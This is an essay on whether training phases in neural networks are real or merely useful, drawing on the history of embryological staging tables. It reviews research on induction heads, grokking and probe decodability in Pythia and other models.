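Embryos of the same species develop at different rates. A chick's pace varies with temperature and the age of the egg, which the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer called "a real nuisance for the observer" in 1828. *A history of normal plates, tables and stages in vertebrate embryology* (Hopwood, 2007) reports that von Baer responded by describing the most usual course of development under favourable conditions. Others divided development however suited their own material. When Albert Oppel tried to compare the organs of different vertebrates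 in 1891, he could not use most of the published work, because some authors gave only an embryo's age or length and many defined stages by whichever organ they were studying.

The German anatomist Franz Keibel responded with a series of *Normal Plates*, which ran to 16 volumes between 1897 and 1938. Each volume covered one species or a few related ones, and combined drawings of selected embryos with tables. In Keibel's own design, the tables had a row for each embryo and columns for its organs, so readers could see when one organ was ahead of another. Keibel started with the pig and could not fit it into the stages that Oppel had proposed for all vertebrates, such as a "fish" stage, because the pig's organs developed in too different an order.

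Ernst Mehnert thought stages did not work even within a species. An author would pick one typical-looking embryo, describe it exactly and call it a stage, whereas embryologists who examined many embryos found considerable variation. Keibel partly agreed, and avoided the word "stage". But when the anatomist Gustav Schwalbe objected that no plate would ever be statistically normal, Keibel answered that the plates were useful in the laboratory anyway. Karl Peter, one of Keibel's contributors, acknowledged that the drawings showed individual lizards, but thought readers could still use "that disreputable word 'stage'" to put their own specimens in order.

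Experimenters soon needed such a tool because the result of grafting tissue from one embryo to another depends on how far each has developed, and another laboratory must know this to repeat the experiment. The American zoologist Ross Harrison drew up stages for a salamander, described them as "designated arbitrarily", and compared them to a few frames from a film. Harrison never published the full series but sent the drawings to nearly 90 laboratories that asked for them. In *Visual Standards and Disciplinary Change*, Hopwood (2005) recalls working in developmental biology in the 1980s with only two books permanently on the bench, one of which was a table of stages for the frog *Xenopus*.

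Embryologists defined stages differently depending on the work they were doing. In 1951 Viktor Hamburger and Howard Hamilton defined chick stages by features that experimenters could recognise quickly in a living embryo, such as the shape of the limb buds. George Streeter, who had to order a collection of human specimens that was growing to about 8,000, relied more on internal organs seen in thin sections. He staged the later embryos by giving points for changes in eight structures and adding them up. Hopwood notes that this could take hours, which made it too slow to use during an operation.

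Richardson (2021), in *Theories, laws, and models in evo‐devo*, calls embryonic stages "polythetic" because each is a bundle of features, some of which an embryo in that stage may lack. If a stage has seven typical features and an embryo needs any five of them, two embryos in that stage may have only three in common. Such stages resemble Boyd's property clusters, except that nobody has to identify a mechanism that holds the features together. Richardson also considers the boundaries between stages entirely arbitrary, because development is continuous.

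### What a stage leaves out

The philosopher Alan Love argued in 2010 that normal stages are idealisations because they deliberately ignore variation that biologists know about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, biologists remove variation twice, first by raising animals in constant conditions and then by defining stages using features that vary little. This lets them repeat one another's experiments, communicate clearly and predict what an embryo will do next.

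Biologists who study development this way may miss plasticity, the capacity of the same genes to produce different forms in different environments. Caterpillars of the American peppered moth, for example, are green on willow and brown on birch. A laboratory that raised every caterpillar on willow could produce an excellent series of stages without ever seeing a brown one. Its biologists might then conclude that the environment hardly matters, even though they had never varied it. Biologists also tend to choose laboratory species that respond little to their surroundings, which makes plasticity even easier to miss.

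On Love's account, biologists keep an old scheme of stages and add new ones that ignore different details, instead of making the old scheme more accurate. A physicist who ignores friction, by contrast, can often add it back later to get a more accurate answer.

Love's two remedies follow from this. The first is to study a wider range of organisms, including some without standard stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Developmental Biology* cites work on dung beetle horns that produced some of the most persuasive evidence that plasticity matters in evolution. The second is to divide the same development by different features. The new division will also hide variation, but it can reveal variation that the old one hid. The two divisions need not merge into a single scheme, since their boundaries may not match. Lowe, in *Managing variation in the investigation of organismal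 development*, sees a further opportunity in standards that include more natural variation from the start.

### Staging a sea urchin

Heyland and Hodin (2014), in *A detailed staging scheme for late larval development in Strongylocentrotus purpuratus*, show how much selection goes into a usable set of stages. The larva of the purple sea urchin swims for one to three months while a juvenile urchin forms inside it. Heyland and Hodin checked hundreds of larvae for dozens of features, looking for ones that appeared in a consistent order.

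Heyland and Hodin left out spines and shell plates that form outside the rudiment, because their timing varied relative to the rudiment even among larvae in the same container. Where two features inside the rudiment varied in order, they accepted either as a marker of the stage. For instance, a larva is in Stage 3 if it has a branched piece of skeleton, a speck of skeleton in a tube foot, or both. The first skeleton appeared at different points in the growth of the soft tissue, so they made two parallel schemes, with eight stages for soft tissue and ten for skeleton.

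Heyland and Hodin then compared larvae at 12°C and 16°C. The colder larvae developed more slowly but went through the skeletal stages in the same order. The researchers also raised larvae in five places, with different water and food, and noticed no exceptions. These results are better evidence than the original consistency, which they had selected for.

However, some of the stages could not have come in a different order. In Stage 9 the second ring of skeleton in a tube foot is more than half complete, and in Stage 10 it is complete. No larva could go through those two stages in reverse, so they form one of Brainerd's measurement sequences. The position of Stage 8 is more informative, because that stage begins when a crossbar forms in a spine, and a tube foot could in principle have half-finished its second ring before then. But the larvae in the temperature comparison had reached Stage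 6 at most, so the evidence on the order of these two events comes from the less formal observations.

### Stages as coordinates for training runs

Researchers who compare two training runs face the same problem as Harrison's colleagues. Step 3,000 may come early in one model's development and late in another's. One remedy is to compare the runs at the same percentage of their length. Lecointre, Schnell and Teletchea (2020), in *Hierarchical analysis of ontogenetic time to describe heterochrony*, compared four species of freshwater fish in this way. They recorded 53 features, from the first cell divisions to the complete fins. The features appeared in largely the same order in all four species, but at different percentages of development. At 10% of its development, the huchen, a relative of the salmon, had no rudimentary heart or eyes, while the other three species did. The tench was ahead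 of the others at 5% of its development but had fallen behind when it reached 75%.

Percentages work less well for networks because the researcher decides when a run ends. Step 7,150 is 5% of the way through a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, but would be 10% of the way through if the researcher had stopped the run halfway. In the fish, by contrast, development was complete when all the recorded structures were present.

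Events inside the run make better landmarks. Suppose that a small model's accuracy on some task is *t*/(*t* + 3000) at step *t*, and a larger model's is *t*/(*t* + 1500). They reach 50% at steps 3,000 and 1,500, so a researcher could treat those checkpoints as the same stage and compare the models' internal states there. If this alignment also holds for internal states, a probe that can first decode the relevant information at step 1,000 in the small model should first decode it near step 500 in the larger one, since both models have 25% accuracy at those steps. If the information instead becomes decodable at step 1,000 in both, the researcher needs a separate set of stages for each measure, as Heyland and Hodin did.

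Landmarks also limit where a scheme applies. Richardson points out that Hamburger and Hamilton's later chick stages are hard to use on a mouse because they refer to the beak and feathers. Similarly, stages defined by induction heads would not help describe a network without attention heads.

One training run can have several valid divisions into phases. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues drew two boundaries for word forms, both within roughly the first 5,000 steps of Pythia's training, while Biderman and colleagues linked a change after step 65,000 to term frequency. A researcher choosing checkpoints would want the earlier boundaries to study grammar, but might want the later one to study how models learn rare facts. The two divisions would conflict only if they were meant to explain the same errors differently.

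A division into phases is easier to judge when its purpose is stated. A developer worried about a dangerous skill might mark the start of a new phase at the first checkpoint where the model succeeds in 1% of attempts. The network need not change in any special way at 1% for the developer to check whether that threshold leaves enough time to add safeguards, and to move it if it does not.

Some researchers already make similarly modest claims about their stages. Hoogland and colleagues claimed their stages only for the transformers they had studied. Wang and colleagues used those stages as landmarks but placed two of the boundaries 500 steps later. That difference matters little for a landmark in a run of 50,000 steps, though it would matter a great deal if the boundary were a sudden event inside the network.

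Love's warning also applies to neural network training. Many studies of training use Pythia, so a pattern that recurs across them may depend on Pythia's particular data, architecture or learning rate. Treating one course of development as normal can also hide interesting runs. In the modular addition experiments by Hu and colleagues, 34 of 40 runs took the same route. A chart of normal development would show that route and omit the other six runs, including the two that took the direct route, which learned fastest on average. Applying Love's remedies would mean studying other model families and more seeds, and using unrelated measures to divide the same runs into phases.

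### Whether usefulness is enough

Embryologists' stages are idealisations because embryologists know what variation the stages ignore and can go back and look at it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported a loss of information that had not happened, so their compression phase was a mistake and cannot be defended as an idealisation.

A harder objection is that the position is just conventionalism, since people choose the features, thresholds and dividing lines. But those choices do not determine what happens in the next embryo or training run. Geographers could have put zero longitude through Paris instead of Greenwich, but that would not have moved Paris closer to London. Heyland and Hodin likewise chose which features to track, but the larvae at 12°C could still have developed them in a different order.

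Researchers can test whether training phases are more than a convention by assigning checkpoints in new runs to phases using some measures, then using the phases to predict other measures. They should compare these predictions with ones based only on the training loss or the step number. If the phases don't improve on those predictions, they may still be handy labels. If they do, the most likely explanation is that something in the network or the training process makes the measures change together.

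Embryologists faced the same question. Streeter at first avoided the word "stage" because it implied too much precision, but later concluded that human organs do follow "a definite and invariable schedule". In the sea urchin, features inside the rudiment were more closely synchronised with each other than with features outside it, which suggests that the rudiment develops partly as a unit. Lecointre and colleagues argue further that names for stages must explain as well as describe, which for them means reflecting evolutionary descent. That requirement is too strict for a label used only to tell another laboratory which checkpoint to load. But if researchers can keep making good predictions from a phase, it is more than a convenience, and the idealisation view then becomes a modest realism about whatever produces the pattern.

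A useful description can also lead people to believe in more than it requires. The biologist Ernst Haeckel noticed that many animal embryos pass through a stage shaped like a two-layered sac, which he named the gastrula. He then inferred that an ancestral animal of the same form, the Gastraea, had once existed. Researchers can divide training into phases without believing that each phase corresponds to a state of the network, just as biologists can use the gastrula stage without believing in the Gastraea.

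### Where the comparison with embryos fails

Embryos develop reliably in part because they inherit controls that evolved over many generations. An embryo has to stay alive at every stage, so natural selection acts on the intermediate forms as well as the adult. A training run has no comparable inherited controls. Researchers do keep network designs that train well, but they judge those designs mainly by the finished model, and an intermediate checkpoint, such as the one at step 500, doesn't have to perform any task.

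Any regularity in the order of training must therefore come from something else, such as the data, the architecture, the optimiser or the initial weights. In a deep linear network, for example, the strengths of the patterns in the data determine the order in which the network learns them. A researcher who changed those strengths would get a different order, and neither run would be abnormal. Embryologists can contrast normal development with disease or injury, but "normal" training usually means training with default settings.

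Embryologists also have the advantage that many of their features are either present or absent, such as a speck of skeleton in a larva. A probe's accuracy can take any value, so anyone dividing a training run into phases must choose thresholds as well as features.

In other respects, networks are easier to divide into stages than developing animals are. Heyland and Hodin had to check that mounting larvae under a microscope did not slow their growth, and found that mounted and unmounted larvae both advanced about two stages in 48 hours. Copying a network's weights does not disturb its training. Unlike embryologists, who cannot rerun the same embryo's development, researchers can also restart training from a saved checkpoint, change one setting and see whether the later stages still follow.

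## Are the changes abrupt inside the network?

Language models often gain an ability within a small part of a training run. One might expect the network's internal workings to change just as quickly if phases are real configurations of the network, but gradually if phases come from measurement. Researchers who have looked inside networks during training have found both gradual change behind sudden improvements and sudden changes that don't show up in the overall loss curve.

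### The induction-head transition

The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads, which depend on another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys", and a text that has already used the name once has just reached "urs" again. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, has copied information about each token into the internal state of the token after it, so the state at the first "leys" contains information about "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head uses that information to find the first "leys" and raises the score of "leys" as the next token. Neither head can produce this effect without the other.

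Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, as the difference between its loss at the 50th token of a passage and its loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. The training loss, which had been leveling off, also briefly fell faster, producing a small bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

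The models also began to make the mistakes that such a circuit would cause. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". The word "Mrs" had appeared twice before, followed by "Dursley" both times.

How sudden this change looks depends on the time scale. The window covers only 1–2% of training for the large models, but the amount of text a model has seen doubles over that period. At Pythia's batch size, the window would last about 1,200 updates. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so they could not tell precisely whether the different changes happened at the same time.

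They also acknowledged that induction heads might not be the cause. Perhaps the models were learning to combine layers in general, and both the heads and the other improvements followed from that. A test with "smeared keys" speaks against this explanation, at least for small models. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. The researchers replaced the key *k*ⱼ of token *j* with

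*σk*ⱼ + (1 − *σ*)*k*ⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own *σ* between 0 and 1. A head can then search for tokens by what came before them, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, although they had no layers to combine. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than before. The usual delay therefore seems to come at least partly from the need to get two heads working together.

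### Gradual parts of a sudden change

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the parts behind the jump in accuracy. They showed a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters, each with a randomly chosen label, then showed one of the characters again and asked for its label. For a while the network guessed between the two labels it had just seen, so its accuracy stayed at 50%. Then accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

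The researchers used clamping, which holds chosen internal values fixed throughout training so that the rest of the circuit can develop around them. They identified three subcircuits that developed smoothly, and proposed that the jump came from their interaction. One subcircuit copies the chosen label to the output, a step that many researchers had assumed was easy to learn.

A network's ability could rise sharply even if its parts improve steadily. Suppose three parts each improve linearly from useless (0) to perfect (1) over 1,000 steps, and the network's ability is their product. Halfway through, each part is at 0.5 but the ability is only at 0.125. Half of the improvement in ability comes in the last 206 steps. Training can sharpen the rise further, as it does with the paired weights in a deep linear network.

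The network had several induction heads, and their contributions were largely additive. Switching off either the strongest head or all the others left accuracy at about 98%. The interaction between subcircuits explains the sharp transition better than the number of heads does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, attributes the transition to the combined effect of many gradually developing heads. But adding gradual curves together gives another gradual curve. Singh and colleagues also found that networks with only one working head in the second layer still changed suddenly, though somewhat later.

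Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the problem much further. Their network receives a list of labelled items and must give the label of one of them. It has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the vector for each item, which is about 115,000 weights when *D* is 64. They proved that 19 numbers, called pseudo-parameters, are enough to describe the whole network at every step of training if all the weights start at zero.

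Only three of the 19 grew large in experiments. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose own item matches it, and the last sends that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head still emerged in almost the same way, slightly sooner. They then proved that the three always emerge in the same order and that, for long contexts, the total time grows roughly with the square of the context length.

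This comes close to the explanation that Brainerd wanted for a stage. It involves no jumps inside the network, because the proofs treat training as a continuous flow and all three numbers change smoothly. But the proofs assume a heavily simplified setting, and language models meet none of its conditions: the network must start at zero and train on the average over all possible data, and the data must look the same after any rotation of the item or label vectors.

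### An ability that outlasts its parts

If a new phase begins when a circuit forms, one might expect the circuit to last as long as the phase. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, each of which uses about a billion weights per token. At up to ten checkpoints per model, Xu supplied sequences of random tokens that contained the pair A B once and ended with A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times its attention to a typical position.

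The heads that first passed this test overlapped little with those that passed it at the end of training. Xu divided the number of heads in both groups by the number in either group, and got 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo, every early head still passed at the end, and the overlap was low only because others joined later. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern. OLMoE's top two initially gave B more than 150 times the typical attention, but ended at three times and one time. The final circuits had only three or four heads, so a single head makes a large difference to these fractions. Xu also had only one training run per model.

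Some of the heads that seemed to leave the circuit were still part of it but performed a different step. Xu switched off the heads that seemed to leave, both before and after they did, and measured how often the model still predicted B. In Pythia, this reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but had no clear effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, it still reduced accuracy by 4 points at the end. The two strongest of those heads had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, another step in the same process that Xu's test for induction heads does not detect.

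Xu concludes that the ability is stable while the parts that implement it change. The ability did persist, but accuracy on this test apparently fell. It must have been above 10% when the circuits formed, because losing a few heads lowered it by 10 points, and it was only 4–5% at the final checkpoints. That is still far above chance, since B could be any of 9,900 tokens.

The arrangement of roles therefore persists even as the heads filling them change. Some heads find the earlier A, and others copy what came after it. On Khalidi's account, the period after the transition can still be a natural kind, because the roles can go on causing the same behaviour. But the period can't be defined by a list of heads. A researcher who identified it by the heads active at its start would conclude that it had ended while the model was still continuing repeated sequences.

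Xu also followed attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In OLMo, their share of all heads rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints in the study, and Xu calls this a sharp phase transition. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training, so the rise may have been gradual. Still, it happened while the amount of training text slightly more than doubled, whereas OLMoE needed a fortyfold increase to go from 3.5% to 70%. Xu reports that the two models had the same training data, so the difference probably comes from something else in their design or training.

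### Function-vector heads

An abrupt change and a gradual one can also happen in the same training run. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, function-vector heads produce a compact code for that task. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer illustrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

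In seven Pythia models measured at eight checkpoints, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and were still rising when training ended at step 143,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which declined as the new function developed. No head was observed to change in the opposite direction.

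The two kinds of head also matter for different measures of in-context learning. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads while leaving function-vector heads on hardly affected accuracy on prompts with examples, but switching off function-vector heads reduced it considerably. Induction heads usually mattered more for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, in-context learning arrives in one early burst. Accuracy on prompts with examples starts to improve at about the same time but keeps improving for the rest of the run. A claim that a model has entered its "in-context learning phase" therefore means little without a stated measure.

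### Grokking

Grokking seems to be the clearest case of a sudden change when judged by accuracy on unseen examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, the task Hu and colleagues also used. The network had to give the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and the network soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

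The researchers worked out how the trained network does the sums. It treats numbers as positions around a circle, much as a clock face does when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. For numbers *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is highest when *c* is the right answer. A single wave of this sort gives almost the same score to some wrong answers, so the network adds together waves with five different values of *w*. Their peaks all coincide only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, the network did slightly better.

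Knowing the algorithm let them look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated a restricted loss, using only the five frequencies, to measure how well the network would do with the general method alone. They also calculated an excluded loss, with those frequencies removed, to measure how well it would do by memorisation. They call these losses progress measures because both change smoothly and start to change before the behaviour does.

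The measures divided the run into three periods. The network memorised its training sums until about epoch 1,400. From then until about epoch 9,400, the general method grew steadily stronger while accuracy on new sums stayed low. In the last period, up to about epoch 14,000, weight decay (a rule that keeps shrinking all the weights) removed the competing memorised solution, and accuracy on new sums jumped. The network had already built the general method by then, so dating the change by accuracy would place it thousands of epochs after it began.

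*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies the same approach to other mathematical operations and describes the three periods as "partially overlapping". The memorised solution and the general method are distinct mechanisms, and researchers can remove one and leave the other. But the network contains both for much of the run, in changing proportions, so epochs 1,400 and 9,400 are convenient dividing points in a gradual change.

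Researchers could calculate the progress measures only after finding the five frequencies in the finished network, which seriously limits their practical use. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way. They also note that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to the training of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and how often each example appears.

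### Sudden changes under smooth curves

Abrupt internal changes can also fail to show up in overall performance. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learns three tasks, each of which assigns different labels to the same items. The network is given four items with their labels and must infer which task applies before it can label a fifth. With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in steps, with plateaus at 30–40%, about 75% and finally 100%.

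Each plateau had its own circuit. On the first plateau, the network ignored the four examples and in effect guessed among the tasks. On the second, it used the labels in the examples but not the items they belonged to. On the third, it matched each label with its item. The researchers placed the boundaries where accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps, and separate measures of attention shifted at the same boundaries.

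They also calculated how accurate the second circuit should be. In a version with two tasks and *K* kinds of item, the network has two candidate labels for the last item. If one of them already belongs to another item in the examples, it must be wrong. This happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), so with nine kinds of item the network can identify the correct label half of the time and must choose at random otherwise, for an accuracy of 75%. Measured accuracy closely matched such predictions for different values of *K*. The phase therefore explains the height of the plateau, which they did not use to identify the circuit.

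When the network had several heads per layer, the steps in accuracy were much less apparent. Different heads could form different circuits at the same time, but the circuits still appeared abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is changing smoothly inside.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such changes without deciding beforehand which skill to look for. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides each update to the weights into movements along a few dozen directions. For one example and one direction, the change in loss is roughly

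(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction),

plus a correction for curvature. An update might lower the loss on some example by 0.3 through movement in one direction and raise it by 0.1 through movement in another. An ordinary loss curve would show only the net fall of 0.2. POLCA adds up the changes for each direction over the run, then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

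The researchers tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer fairly well but did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column. At most 51% of the examples in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group found with POLCA. In a model of English with 40 million weights, 22 of the 26 directions that the researchers kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved suddenly while their ordinary loss curves were smooth.

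The count of hidden breakthroughs needs some caution. For a curve *f*, the researchers date the breakthrough to the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where Δ is 100 steps. This finds the point of greatest acceleration, but a smooth curve that takes half the run to rise has such a point too. The formula gives a date to a breakthrough without testing whether there was one. A breakthrough counted as hidden if it came after step 1,000, where the average loss on the addition task had levelled off. By this rule, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. That contrast is unsurprising, since the cut-off was chosen because the ordinary loss was flat after it. A comparison with an older method that assigns changes in loss to individual weights is fairer, and only 1.9% of that method's groups had a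 hidden breakthrough.

### Many breakthroughs or a few phases

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude from these results that a breakthrough suggests "a naturally discrete category", because the model either knows a concept or does not, with little in between. If they are right, carrying may be a natural unit of what the network learns. But a discrete skill is not a phase of training, and finding many discrete skills may count against phases.

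Suppose a model learns 200 skills over 10,000 steps, each in a burst of 100 steps, with the bursts evenly spaced. About two bursts are under way at any moment, so the run has no useful phases, just as a deep linear network with 31 overlapping modes has none. Dividing the run into 200 phases, one for each 50-step interval between the starts of successive bursts, would explain nothing beyond what the list of skills already explains.

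If 60 of 200 skills arrived within the same 100 steps, a change in the network probably made them all possible, and the boundary would be worth naming. Grouping examples with similar curves shows that a single skill can arrive at the same time for many examples, but to support phases, researchers would have to show that different skills arrive together more often than expected by chance. The induction-head transition is the best candidate so far, because one circuit improves predictions for any text with repeated sequences.

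### A transition in a Shakespeare model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* claims that a joint shift in word length and vocabulary, which does not appear in the loss, was a transition of this broader sort. The model has 3.6 million weights and learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At each checkpoint in five runs, the researchers generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Between about epochs 230 and 400, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the number of different wrong words peaked and then fell sharply, and the vocabulary of correct words grew faster.

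The main evidence is statistical. The researchers divided the generated text into 21-word blocks, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for events that occur independently and at random, as in a Poisson distribution. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the ratio for wrong words did the reverse. The researchers interpret this as a reorganisation from scattered successes to regular usage.

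A gradual improvement would produce the same reversal. If each word in a block is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of 21*p* and a variance of 21*p*(1 − *p*). The ratio of variance to mean is therefore 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for wrong ones. As *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and the second rises by the same amount, with no change in how the words are arranged. The way the model generated text could also have made the change look faster than it was, because by default it always wrote the character with the highest score. A tiny change in two scores could then replace one word with another throughout the output. The longer words show that the model's writing changed, but the statistics add little evidence of a phase transition.

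### Abruptness and natural kinds

To call the last part of a grokking run a phase, an essentialist has to find the epoch at which the network first has the general method. The five frequencies strengthen gradually from a very low level, so there is no such epoch, and any cut-off in the restricted loss would be a convention. This matters much less for Boyd or Khalidi, because the frequencies grow together and cause the later improvement on new sums, and removing them destroys that improvement. All of this would hold even if the frequencies had appeared suddenly.

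A jump in behaviour has too many possible causes to identify a natural kind on its own. It may come from parts that depend on each other, as in an induction circuit, from the removal of a competing mechanism, as in grokking, or from the rule used to score the network's output. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and mechanism change at the same time or at the same rate. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

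Abruptness is more useful for judging whether changes that happen together are connected. If two unrelated changes each take 2% of a run and occur at random times, they will overlap in about 4% of runs. If each takes half of the run, they will always overlap. The real chance of brief changes overlapping is higher than 4%, because many changes happen early in training. Even so, the appearance of induction heads and in-context learning within the same 1–2% of a run is some evidence that they are connected. Function-vector heads develop over almost nine-tenths of Pythia's training, so their growth would overlap with nearly any other change.

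## Does decodability before competence mark a phase?

At step 512 of training, Pythia-6.9B chooses between "is" and "are" no better than chance, even after an opening as simple as "The keys to the cabinet". Yet a probe given the model's internal states can already tell singular subjects from plural ones more than nine times out of ten. Saying that the model is in a phase where it has the information but cannot yet use it is a claim about the network only if the model could have learned to choose the right verb before the probe succeeded, or if something identifiable in the network causes the delay.

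He and colleagues examined this gap by separating what the internal states contain from how the readout uses them. The readout is also still learning at step 512, so a wrong verb may come from the internal states or the readout.

### Three measurements of one internal state

The model's score for a token is *h·w*, where *h* is the last internal state and *w* is the token's row of weights in the readout. If *h* changes by Δ*h* and *w* by Δ*w* between two checkpoints, the score changes by

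Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*.

The term Δ*h*·*w* comes from the change in the internal state, *h*·Δ*w* from the change in the readout, and Δ*h*·Δ*w* from both changing together. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how large each term is.

A model's internal state can contain information that its output lacks. Suppose the state is (0.2, 1) after plural subjects and (0.2, −1) after singular ones. A probe that uses the second number always classifies the subject correctly. The model chooses "are" over "is" when the dot product of the state and the difference between the two words' readout rows is positive. If that difference is (1, 0), the dot product is 0.2 after every subject, so the model always chooses "are" and gets half of a balanced test right. If training changes the difference to (1, 1), the dot product becomes 1.2 after plural subjects and −0.8 after singular ones, so the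 model is always right even though its internal states have not changed.

If the plural state also moves to (0.2, 2), its margin rises by 2, from 0.2 to 2.2. The new readout alone adds 1, the new state alone adds nothing, and the other 1 appears only when both change. So even with full access to the weights, there may be no answer to which part of the network caused the increase.

He and colleagues therefore took three measurements of each state. A linear probe shows whether the state separates the two cases in any direction. The model's own output shows whether it separates them in the direction the current readout uses. A readout swap scores the state from one checkpoint with the readout from another, which isolates the term *h*·Δ*w*.

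### Verb agreement in Pythia

The simplest test used 320 sentence openings, made by combining the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". The researchers trained each probe on some nouns and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural. Probes given only a list of which words were in the prompt scored near chance.

In Pythia-6.9B, a probe restricted to a single direction was 60% accurate before training and 93% accurate at step 512, when the model's own output was 50% accurate. By step 2,000, both were 100% accurate. Pythia-1B showed the same pattern, with the probe at 97% and the output at 50% at step 512.

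The researchers also scored the step-512 states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and none did better than chance. The immature readout therefore can't fully explain the wrong verbs. Pythia-6.9B's readout from step 1,000 beats chance on states from its own checkpoint but not on those from step 512, so the internal states had to change as well.

Ordinary next-token prediction provides better evidence of a lagging readout. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, swapping in the step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 at step 256 and by 0.15 at step 512. But only 2.3% of that text was English, and on English the best swap at step 256 lowered the loss by just 0.05. Pythia's training data are overwhelmingly English, so the readout seems to have lagged mostly in languages that were rare in training.

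The final readout had a larger effect on verbs, raising accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5% when applied to Pythia-1B's states from step 1,000. He and colleagues then tested whether this gain depended on the final readout's coordinates, since two checkpoints might arrange the vocabulary in the same way but rotated relative to each other. They rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, which preserves the distances and angles between its rows. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below what the model achieved with its own readout.

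The gain therefore depends on how the arrangement of tokens is oriented relative to the internal states, not on a better arrangement of tokens relative to each other. The readout may have learned that orientation between step 1,000 and the end of training. Or a rotation fitted to the whole vocabulary may have happened to misplace two verbs. Until someone distinguishes these possibilities, the rise to 92.5% is weak evidence that the step-1,000 model was missing only a mature readout.

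Another experiment tested whether the model's choices depend on the decodable information. The researchers identified eight directions through which the final readout separates the verbs, and removed them from the step-1,000 states. The states lost at most 1% of their length, but accuracy with the model's own readout fell from 78% to 50%. The output therefore already relied on information in those directions by step 1,000, which a probe alone could not have shown.

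### When the readout develops

To find out when the readout changes most, He and colleagues combined six measures of change in its recurring patterns, such as how much each pattern's strength changes and how far its direction turns. In all three Pythia models, the combined score was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. When they shifted the six measures in time independently of each other, none of the 200 shifted versions scored as high as the original in the two smaller models (*p* = 0.005, the lowest value the test can give). In Pythia-6.9B, *p* was 0.04. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, the score was highest between 1% and 3% of the way through the main stage of training, but about one in eight shifted versions scored as high (*p* = 0.12).

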